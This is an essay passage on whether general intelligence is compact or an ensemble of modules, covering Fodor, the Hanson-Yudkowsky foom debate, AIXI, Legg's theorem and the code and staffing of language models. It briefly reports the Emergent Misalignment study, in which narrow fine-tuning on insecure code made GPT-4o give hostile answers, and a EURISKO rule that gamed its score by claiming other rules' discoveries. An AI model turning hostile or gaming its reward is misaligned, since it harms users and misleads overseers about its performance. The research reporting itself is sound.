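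Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards that could prove it false. The answer is A and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. Cosmides (1989), in *The Logic of Social Exchange*, replaced the letters and numbers with invented social rules, such as that a man must have a tattoo to eat cassava root. About three-quarters of people then chose the right cards, which were those for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. She concluded that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

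The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the idea of mental modules, but he limited them mainly to perception and language. *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) argues against extending them to the whole mind. He thought the two versions of the card puzzle set different tasks. People given the letters have to test whether a rule is true, whereas people given the cassava version take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. The second task may be easier even for people without a cheat detector.

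Fodor's more general objection was that something has to decide which module should deal with a situation. A cheat detector can begin only after the mind has recognised that an exchange is taking place. Whatever recognises this has to examine every kind of situation, so it cannot be as specialised as the cheat detector. This is close to the question Yudkowsky put to komponisto. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett offered an answer in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005). Enzymes in a cell float among thousands of molecules, and each acts only on those that fit it, without anything matching them up. Modules could work the same way if they all had access to a shared pool of information.

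Barrett's answer explains how modules could divide up familiar problems, but it does less to address Fodor's remaining point that almost any fact may turn out to matter to a belief. A detective may solve a case because of the tide tables, for example, which no module for judging suspects would have used. Fodor thought nobody had any idea how people find the relevant facts, and he did not infer that a simple general mechanism finds them.

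Brain damage provides more direct evidence of specialised parts. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, another Less Wrong post, describes people who can no longer tell faces apart but still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition in which people recognise faces but not objects. If one mechanism did both jobs, damage to it should impair both. The post also cites studies finding that babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones at six months, but are better with human faces by nine months.

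These findings make it very likely that adult brains have specialised circuits, but they do not show that evolution designed each one. The narrowing in infants is evidence against that, because a circuit that becomes specialised for the faces an infant sees has learned its speciality. The patch of cortex that responds to written words must also have learned its speciality, because writing is too recent for evolution to have designed a mechanism for it.

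### One cortex, or 180 areas?

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes. If he was right, the cortex uses one mechanism for tasks that would otherwise require hundreds.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). They operated on newborn animals so that nerves from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar but less orderly map of angles. Similarly, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille.

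These results show that a patch of cortex can learn a job that is not its usual one, but not that all patches are the same. The primary visual cortex of a monkey or a person has at least twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas, and the motor cortex largely lacks a layer that receives signals in other areas. These differences could be just different settings of one shared algorithm, as Byrnes supposes, or the areas could compute different things. The rewired ferrets' untidy maps are compatible with either explanation.

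Anatomists have counted the areas of the cortex. Korbinian Brodmann published the most famous map in 1909, based on how cells were arranged under a microscope. His numbers run up to 52, the figure Yudkowsky gave for each hemisphere, but he used some only for other species, so his human map has a little over forty areas. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas distinguished 107 areas in 1925. Glasser, Coalson, Robinson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, combined several kinds of brain scan from 210 young adults. Their map, labelled version 1.0, has 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new.

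The number of cortical areas identified has risen fourfold in a century because the methods changed, and a better scanner may well raise it again. Even a perfect count of areas would not give the number of mechanisms. If Mountcastle was right, the 180 areas run one algorithm on different inputs. A single area may also contain several mechanisms that no scanner can separate. The maps leave out everything below the cortex, including the hypothalamus and brainstem.

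GPT-2's code defines one layer and creates twelve copies of it, but a map of the trained network based on what each layer responds to would show twelve different regions. The network has one mechanism if we count designed complexity and twelve if we count learned complexity. A map of the adult brain can't separate the two because it shows only their combined result.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

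Robin Hanson, the economist who defended Cyc, debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it outpaces everyone else. Much of the debate was about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture (its general way of learning and thinking) or from the content it has accumulated.

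Like Lenat, Hanson thought content mattered more. By content he meant methods and skills as well as facts. He believed no small team could produce enough of it alone, so teams would have to share and trade, and any that refused would fall behind. Hanson expected AI to grow as an economy does, through a great many modest improvements in many places.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into architecture could be worth more than any amount of accumulated content. He argued that because chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, evolution needed only a fairly small change in design to produce a species that can go to the Moon. He therefore thought a small team that found the right architecture could overtake the whole world, since its system would acquire the content by itself. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could trade much of what they had learned, because each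 would store it in its own form.

Hanson replied that the human advantage comes largely from culture. People can copy one another's discoveries, so each generation starts with more than the last, whereas a person raised alone in the forest would achieve little more than a chimpanzee. This is a good answer to the claim that individual brainpower explains the Moon landing, but a weaker defence of content, because the ability to accumulate culture must depend on some difference between human and chimpanzee brains, and that difference may be small.

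Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later named the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. A system that gets better at research can use that ability to improve itself, and the returns are how much further improvement results. These returns soon fall if general intelligence consists of thousands of unrelated parts, because improving one part does little for the others. If one mechanism accounts for most of general intelligence, every improvement to it helps throughout the system, including with the next improvement.

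Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over a new case in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that a simple architecture had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of the game, contrary to what Hanson's view would suggest. Hanson answered in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that a simple system for one narrow task is little evidence of how many tools a general system needs. His answer is fair, because few other human activities have fixed rules and let a program practice millions of times at no risk.

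Language models are a better test because they are much broader, and neither man's view fits them entirely. Hanson had expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's structured database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, they learned from ordinary writing without Cyc, using a general architecture that a few people could describe in a short paper. But the models also needed a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that content is the bottleneck. A small team that discovered the architecture by itself would still have had to pay for the computers, and once Google researchers published it in 2017, Google's rivals could use it too.

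### Is general intelligence "compact"?

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* states the old dispute more precisely. It calls general intelligence compact if a single method, not composed of many narrower ones, can efficiently handle real-world problems. The alternative is an ensemble, which uses a narrow method for each kind of problem and has some way of selecting, producing and combining these methods. A short program is not necessarily compact in this sense, because it can work by generating and running a huge number of other programs.

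The two hypotheses make different predictions about transfer, the effect of getting better at one task on performance at others. A compact intelligence that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting elections, while an ensemble would have to learn about elections separately. The post therefore predicts much slower progress if general intelligence is an ensemble, and perhaps no strongly superhuman AI at all, because each improvement would help in only one field. One reader asked why an AI could not learn all the fields, especially if many copies of it can work in parallel. The post's economic argument does not overcome this objection, since the work of learning a thousand fields has to be done only once if the results can be copied.

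The author leans towards the ensemble, mainly because the brain has specialised circuits. Another argument comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The usual reply is that real problems are a tiny, orderly subset of the possible ones. The author accepts this but suspects that the world is not orderly enough for a single method to exploit. A commenter answered that order is different from simplicity. For example, on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow peaks, a searcher who knows where the peaks are can do extremely well, but has to learn the position of each one.

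The same commenter thought the post should distinguish three kinds of intelligence:

- A simple one applies the same process to every task without adapting itself.
- An adaptable one builds a special process for each kind of task when it meets it.
- A fixed ensemble has many special processes but can do little outside them.

People seem to be mostly adaptable, with some fixed parts. Komponisto's machine, as described in 2010, is a fixed ensemble. The original poster replied that their ensemble was meant to include the adaptable kind, and that a better way of building special processes makes a mind learn new subjects faster but does not immediately improve what it already does. That is true of a person, who can't go back to school for every subject. But an AI developer can train a new model from scratch on all the old material, and regularly does, so a better learning method can improve performance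 in every field with one training run.

Language models have provided new evidence for both sides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same type on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. This should have been easy for a network that had learned the law of gravity, but the network's predictions implied a nonsensical force law that changed with the sample of solar systems. It had apparently learned many local rules that work for orbits and nothing more general. But the network was small and trained only on orbits, so it may not be typical of models trained on most of human writing.

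Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can affect its behavior surprisingly widely. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. If the model were a collection of separate modules, changing the one for code should not have affected the others. But this was a change in how the model behaved, and skills may not spread as easily.

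Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models of the time generalised dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but may have a less successful career than a talented classmate who practises for a hundred. He suspected that people have some better general way of learning that researchers have yet to reproduce, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution cannot have prepared them for either. A month earlier, on the same podcast, Karpathy guessed that a "cognitive core", which keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts, might eventually need only about a billion parameters.

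Yudkowsky no longer argues from a list of subsystems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown, because engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters but not the resulting mind. On this account, the process can be simple while the mind is as complicated as komponisto expected. If someone built the kind of core Karpathy guesses is possible, and it worked, that would show that much of the complication was stored facts.

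## How short can a generally intelligent program be in theory?

Karpathy's guess of a billion parameters for a cognitive core comes from experience with trained networks. Some theorists have instead defined an ideal learner mathematically and asked how short a program for it could be. They have written a one-line definition of a universally intelligent agent, and they have proved that any program able to learn every pattern up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

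### Predicting with every program at once

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an ideal way to predict a sequence of bits. It treats every possible program as a guess about what is generating the sequence, and it trusts short programs more than long ones. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains, the weight of a sequence x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

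where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. This weight is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff's method discards the programs whose output disagrees with the sequence so far and compares the total weight of those that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1.

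Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, a 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, so if we consider only these two programs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

The method learns fast, making at most 1,000 wrong guesses on an endless sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. It always guesses the bit with more weight behind it, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one and never falls below 2^−1,000, the weight of the correct program, so it can halve at most 1,000 times.

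Marcus Hutter extended this method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. Each program now stands for a possible environment, which responds to the agent's actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which without its subscripts for the sums is

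aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all environments q that fit the history so far and lead to one particular future. The bracket contains the total reward in that future, from the current cycle k to the last cycle m. The alternating max and Σ look ahead much as a chess program does, choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the possible responses. The result, aₖ, is the action to take now.

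Hutter considers AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm. He sees no reason why a short formula could not produce all the variety of intelligent behaviour, since the rule z → z² + c produces endlessly detailed fractals. Unlike that rule, which any home computer can use to draw the fractals, AIXI cannot run on any computer.

AIXI also starts with no knowledge of the world. Hutter points out that a robot controlled by it would need a teacher. Without one, the robot might work perfectly until its battery ran down and then stop for good, before it had any chance to learn about recharging. He concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch, so even the ideal learner would need some additional design.

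### Why nobody can run AIXI

Solomonoff's weights are uncomputable because no general method can distinguish programs that will never print another bit from those that just take a very long time to do so. For example, a program might print the sequence so far, then check even numbers one by one for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and print a 1 if it finds one. We would have to know whether the conjecture is false to know whether this program's weight counts towards a 1.

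A computer can approximate the weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot tell how close it has come. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, which means that some procedure eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that is not limit-computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. However, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

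Even a restricted search soon becomes impossible as the programs get longer. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so each added bit doubles the number to test. The table assumes a computer that tests a billion programs a second.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 39 billion years |
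| 400 bits | 2.6 × 10^120 | 8 × 10^103 years |

At 25 bytes a line, 400 bits is two lines of code. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, cites an estimate that the universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. Testing every possible two-line file would take more operations than that.

### Buying a short program with running time

Hutter also designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Called AIXItl, it considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

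1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string of a chosen length and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough.
2. In each cycle, it runs all these programs for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, records what happens, and starts the next cycle.

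Without the proofs, a useless program could win every time by printing a huge estimate. One of EURISKO's rules earned a high score in a similar way, by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, because its code contains them only as numbers. Raising l from a thousand bits to a million adds only about ten bits to the code. But each action takes about 2^l × t steps, or about 10^307 when l is 1,000 bits and t is a million steps. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

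So if any program can do what people do, and somebody could prove that its estimates are sound, a very short program can do the same given enough time, however complicated the original is. For AIXItl to include a program as large as LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has 3.2 trillion bits, the factor 2^l would have nearly a trillion digits. Nobody knows how to write the required proof for such a network either.

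Code-breaking shows the same tradeoff between program length and running time on a smaller scale. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method whose public key is the product of two large secret primes. A program that decrypts messages can be very short if it finds the primes by trial and error, but for keys of the usual size it would never finish in practice. Adding one of the primes makes the program about a thousand bits longer, but it then runs in a fraction of a second.

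Practical versions of AIXI avoid the enormous search by giving up generality. The most powerful one Hutter described in 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a restricted family of prediction rules instead of all programs, and samples possible futures at random instead of examining every one. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of old arcade games this way. DeepMind's program for 49 Atari games came close in 2015, but by training a neural network rather than searching through programs.

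### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method is short and completely general, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no program a computer can run is both as short and as general.

In his proof, a predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, however late. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every n,

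if p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c.

The proof takes any predictor p and constructs a sequence that p never learns. The first bit is the opposite of what p guesses when it is run before any bits have appeared, and each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses when given all the bits so far, so every guess is wrong. For example, if p always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence alternates between 0 and 1.

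A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions, c bits long, for reversing its guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n. So K(p) + c > n, which gives the theorem. The limit also applies to predictors that guess at random, because another sequence can keep their success rate no better than chance.

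Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, since some predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits can learn all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and makes its predictions from one that matches the sequence so far. Some programs will stop producing output, and the predictor needs a way to determine when to stop waiting for them. It therefore contains the number of programs that will continue forever. This number makes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and there is no general way to compute it. So the extra complexity, unlike Cyc's assertions, is not a store of facts about the world.

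Legg's limit applies only to a predictor that has to succeed on every sequence up to a certain complexity. A predictor can be far simpler than a particular sequence it learns. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with zeros. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, however complicated the repeated block is.

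A second theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. In any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose such a proof existed for n equal to a billion. A short program could list all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. This program would need only some fixed code and about thirty bits to specify n. The predictor would then have a very short description, contradicting the first theorem, which implies that its complexity is close to a billion bits.

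Legg estimated m at around 1,000 bits, or only five lines of code. He concluded that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. Language models have been developed largely this way, but that only weakly supports his explanation, since it is also hard to prove useful things about much less general programs. In a later report, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) wrote that there is "no hope" of building a learning algorithm that can learn any computable data.

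### Which sequences cause the trouble?

Legg's theorem does not contradict Solomonoff's result, because the sequence that defeats a predictor comes from running the predictor and taking the opposite of each prediction, and no computer can run Solomonoff's method.

The theorem is also compatible with short programs such as AIXItl, because these programs do not have to handle sequences that take too long to generate. Legg described a fixed-length predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit within 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n. It tries all programs of up to n bits with a time limit and uses the first one that fits the bits seen so far. Hibbard points out that 2^n exceeds the estimated number of operations in the history of the universe once n is more than 400, and argues that this short predictor can therefore learn any sequence our universe can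 generate.

This predictor is no more practical than AIXItl. After reading only 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, it would need some 10^60 steps to make its next prediction. Hibbard left open whether any predictor could be this general and still fast enough to run.

Legg had shown that his argument also works when the measure of complexity includes a time limit. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so any fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to generate as its own guesses. A short program can still be extremely general if it has enough time.

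### Applying the theorems to a real project

A training program such as *nanoGPT*, adapted to predict bits one at a time, would also be a predictor in Legg's sense. It would fail to predict the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. A program to generate that sequence would need nanoGPT's 600 lines, the library they use and a few more lines, but an AI system doesn't have to predict the sequence to be useful.

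People want AI systems to deal with things such as language, machines and other people, which have a lot of structure in common. Solomonoff induction and AIXI escape the "no free lunch" theorems by favouring structured problems, according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). A practical system can favour the particular kinds of structure found in our world and ignore most of the sequences covered by Legg's theorem.

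The main exception is competition, because a rival trader or enemy general who can observe an opponent's predictions has a reason to do the opposite of what the opponent expects. Hibbard simulated this with a predictor and an evader that learned each other's behaviour using lookup tables. After each round, the winner got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources, although frequent random moves could prevent this. His results suggest that a general AI system facing capable rivals would need plenty of computing power, but they do not show that its code would have to be long.

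Legg's theorem does not require people to write a complex predictor by hand. If we treat *nanoGPT*'s 600 lines as the predictor and its training text as the start of the sequence, what the network learns from the text adds nothing to the predictor's length. If we treat the trained network as the predictor, its parameters do count, but training produced them. The smallest GPT-2 has about a billion bits of parameters, so according to the theorem it cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of, say, two billion bits. The theorem does not determine whether it could learn to do a particular job.

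Calculating a minimum number of lines from Legg's theorem would require values for n, the complexity of the sequences a general AI system must predict, and for the constant c, which depends on the programming language. Nobody knows either value. Even with both, the limit would apply only if the system had to learn all sequences of that complexity.

Hutter's results do not provide a practical number either. AIXItl shows that the code can be very short if running time does not matter, but every real project has limited computing power. A useful estimate would give the minimum length of a program that can learn on the computers we have, and neither theory provides one.

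Hutter's Human Knowledge Compression Contest is a more realistic test because it uses text from Wikipedia instead of all possible sequences. Contestants compress the text, on the theory that good compression depends on good prediction. The best entry gives an upper limit on the text's complexity. But much of this complexity consists of names, dates and other facts, so the result is weak evidence of how long a program that could learn them would be.

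The theories don't help with counting parts either. AIXI can be defined in one line, but it works by consulting every possible program, and *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* does not count it as compact.

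## How much code and how many people have language models taken?

People who have tried to build a general system have had to estimate the code and labour from experience, because the theorems about ideal learners can't be used to work out how many programmers it would take. Some of their figures can now be compared with the code and labour that language models have taken.

### Dozens of person-years, or five hundred

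Pell (2017), in *How big is an AGI*, asked the developers of OpenCog how many person-years it would take to implement the outlines of an AGI. OpenCog is an open-source project that combines logical reasoning with several kinds of learning. One of its developers, Linas Vepstas, answered that they needed "some dozens of man-years" to get over the next few hurdles. He knew what code to write and what research to do for the next two cycles of work, but he could not see further because the later work depended on the results of that research.

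Vepstas gave no total. He warned that ever since the 1970s there had seemed to be only a few hurdles left, and that the record of clearing them was poor. His figure is therefore a minimum, and it covers only OpenCog's approach. That makes it harder to refute than Lenat's estimates for Cyc, but less useful for budgeting a whole project.

OpenCog founder Ben Goertzel was more optimistic. He called a 2014 book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*, and he had given a talk with almost the same title in 2006. The singularity is the point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow. OpenCog had not produced an AGI by 2024, but the forecast was conditional, and Goertzel can reply that nobody gave his project enough money to really try.

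In March 2017, Pell wrote that he wished a large corporation or a military research organisation would pay for 100 people for five years, or 500 person-years. He also expected the finished software to need special memory hardware. He thought neural networks were useful for processing raw sound and video "at the edges" of a system, but saw no understanding, reasoning or learning at the core of such work. That June, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the neural network architecture that nearly all large language models now use.

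### Carmack's reasons

Carmack's forecast that an AGI would take tens of thousands of lines of code is easier to test, because anyone can count the lines in a published program. He repeated the forecast in early 2023 in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, where he put it at "a few tens of thousands" and gave his reasons.

He began with how much code one person can write. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, and Twitter ran on about 20 million. A programmer who finishes 100 lines every working day writes about 25,000 a year, so 30,000 lines would take a little over a year and 20 million would take 800 years. The program's length therefore matters a lot to someone working alone, but that isn't evidence that the program is short.

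He turned to DNA for that. A person's entire DNA is less than a gigabyte, and he put the part for the brain at about 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". Kurzweil made the same argument and got a slightly smaller result. But at 25 bytes a line, 40 megabytes is 1.6 million lines, about fifty times Carmack's own estimate. For 30,000 lines to be enough, 98 per cent of the brain's share would have to be padding or instructions that an AGI can do without. Byrnes has argued that an AGI could do without much of it, but Carmack didn't explain why the remainder should be so small. His DNA argument is a reason to doubt estimates of billions of lines, but it is too imprecise to distinguish thirty thousand lines from a million.

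Carmack's better evidence was his claim that the source code for GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding program AlphaFold ran to thousands of lines each, "not even tens of thousands". He described each as a simple program exploited at massive scale. If each of the half-dozen ideas he thought were missing took as much code as one of these systems, the total would still be in the tens of thousands of lines. He gave no exact counts, and outsiders can't check his figure for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not published the code that trained it.

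Carmack also conceded that these programs are "built on top of a big framework of supporting ecosystem stuff". Telmo Menezes's objection about libraries therefore concerns code that he had deliberately left out.

Carmack thought one person might write the core program, but he expected many more to work on the project. He said a team of researchers was still more likely to succeed than he was, and he put his own chances at perhaps a couple of per cent. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that once a program could learn about as well as a toddler with severe learning difficulties, "you can deploy an army of engineers", along with cognitive scientists and specialists in child development, to find the best way of educating it. He guessed that running one AGI would at first take thousands of graphics processors and might cost $1,000 an hour.

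### From 200 lines to a chat model

Andrej Karpathy's teaching programs are the best evidence on how short the core of a language model can be, because he wrote them to be as short as possible. The smallest is *microgpt*, whose 200 lines split text into tokens, define the network, calculate how each parameter affects the error, train the network, and generate text from it, all without a library. The network has only 4,192 parameters. It trains in about a minute on a laptop and then generates plausible new names.

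The 600 lines of *nanoGPT* can train a network thousands of times as large, but the result only continues text. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which produces a chat model, has 8,304 lines in 44 files according to its README. That is about fourteen times as many lines, although the method of predicting the next token is the same. The code prepares the text, trains the network, trains it further on conversations, tests it, and runs a web page where people can talk to it. A line count for a language model means little unless we know which of these stages it includes.

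Training the cheapest version of the model takes just under four hours on eight graphics processors and costs about $100. This version gets 31.5 per cent right on a large set of four-choice exam questions, where guessing would get 25. It solves 8.5 per cent of a set of short programming exercises and 4.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, which rises to 7.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. Karpathy says that talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. A version with 1.9 billion parameters costs about $800 and outperforms GPT-2, but he writes that it falls far short of modern models such as GPT-5.

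To get from the $100 model to one at GPT-2's level, a user has to change three lines of the script that starts the training. The changes download more text, add layers, and make the network process less text at a time so that it fits in memory. This is good evidence for Carmack's idea of a simple program exploited at massive scale. At least at this size, the two models differ almost entirely in text and computing time.

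But those few lines have to be well chosen. In October 2025, training a model slightly better than GPT-2 with *nanochat* took about 12 hours and cost about $300. The README of a later version gives about two hours and $48 for a model of GPT-2's ability. Since both used the same kind of machine, most of the sixfold saving must come from better choices of method and data. The same README puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000.

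### The software underneath

The line count for *nanochat* comes with a second figure, the 2,004 lines in a file that lists the packages it needs and their exact versions. The packages are far larger than this list. The main one is PyTorch, the library that does the network's arithmetic on graphics processors. Installing PyTorch takes 245 megabytes and Python another 107. PyTorch has well over a million lines of source code, and the Linux kernel, which Menezes asked about, reached about 40 million in 2025. By this reckoning, someone who runs *nanochat* relies on tens of millions of lines written by other people, in addition to Karpathy's 8,000.

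Most of those lines, however, have nothing to do with language models. The kernel consists largely of drivers for hardware that a training machine does not have. PyTorch supports a huge range of networks and operations, and any one language model uses very few of them. Karpathy tested how much code is necessary by writing llm.c, which trains GPT-2 without PyTorch or Python. The version for an ordinary processor is about 1,000 lines of C in a single file. The version for graphics processors is much faster. It had about 3,000 lines in an early count and still relies on Nvidia's driver and mathematical routines. Both versions need a compiler and an operating system.

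The libraries still saved a lot of work. Karpathy could check llm.c against a working PyTorch program, and most researchers would never have built a language model if they had needed to write every operation by hand. But an estimate of how complicated the finished system must be can leave out most of the libraries, because a much smaller program can do what this one network needs.

Training a very large model requires a lot of extra code, because a network with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one graphics processor. Megatron-LM, an open framework from Nvidia, splits the work in several ways at once. It can divide the arithmetic within a layer among several processors, give different layers to different groups of processors, and run many copies of the whole arrangement on different parts of the text. The processors have to exchange results at every step without waiting too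 long.

Training hardware also breaks down. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 processors and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, or nearly eight a day. Training software therefore has to save its progress constantly and restart from the last good copy. Megatron-LM, one such program, has on the order of a hundred thousand lines, several times Carmack's estimate for an entire AGI. Carmack could exclude this code as part of the framework, since almost none of it affects what the network can learn in principle. That exclusion suits an estimate of the method better than an estimate of the project, because nobody has trained a leading model without software like this.

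### Programs that put a model to work

A trained model only produces text. Booking a flight or fixing a file also requires an agent program, which sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, and sends back the result. The program repeats these steps until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

A software developer's blog post, *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, compares two such programs. By the post's rough figures, OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, most of them generated by AI, and NanoClaw has about 500. OpenClaw owes much of its success to its ready-made connections to other services, including Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord and Gmail. NanoClaw comes without most of these. When a user wants Telegram, the language model adds the connection to that user's copy of NanoClaw by adapting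 existing code or writing new code.

OpenClaw and NanoClaw have much the same purpose but differ about a thousandfold in length, so lines of code are not a reliable measure of ability. NanoClaw is short partly because its count excludes the code the model later writes. Carmack's count likewise excludes whatever the system later learns. The blogger sees a practical drawback in leaving code for the model to write. When OpenClaw had a security flaw that let a website take control of the agent, its developers could repair it in one place. If NanoClaw had a similar flaw, every user might have a slightly different version of it. OpenClaw's extra half a million lines make the system more uniform and easier to support, but they don't make its model more intelligent.

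In komponisto's picture, an AGI is a large collection of narrow components. OpenClaw's connections are roughly that kind of component, included before anyone needs them. NanoClaw is closer to the "skill acquisition module" that a reader proposed in 2014, because it makes a component when one is needed. It can do this only because the language model can already program.

| Software | Lines of code | What it can do | What it still needs |
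|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt (2026) | 200 | Train a tiny network to invent names | Python |
| *nanoGPT* (2023) | About 600 | Train the smallest GPT-2, which continues text | PyTorch, text, graphics processors |
| llm.c (2024) | About 1,000 or 3,000 | Train the same network without PyTorch | A compiler, text; Nvidia's routines for the fast version |
| *nanochat* (October 2025) | 8,304 | Train and run a small chat model | PyTorch, text, example conversations, graphics processors |
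| Megatron-LM | On the order of 100,000 | Train a network across thousands of processors | PyTorch, text, a data centre |
| PyTorch | Over a million | Carry out and speed up the arithmetic of any network | A program that defines the network |
| Linux kernel (2025) | About 40 million | Run the computer | Programs to run |
| NanoClaw | About 500 | Let a model use tools and extend its own program | A trained model |
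| OpenClaw | About 500,000 | Let a model use tools and many online services | A trained model |

Adding up this column would make no sense, because several of the programs are alternatives to one another and the largest numbers belong to software that people wrote for other purposes. The code Carmack predicted for an AGI is longer than *nanochat*, the code for a small chat model, and shorter than Megatron-LM, the open code for training a very large one.

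### Counting the people

Technical reports on language models usually name the people who worked on them, and the lists have grown very fast.

| Report | Year | People named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Nearly 300 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

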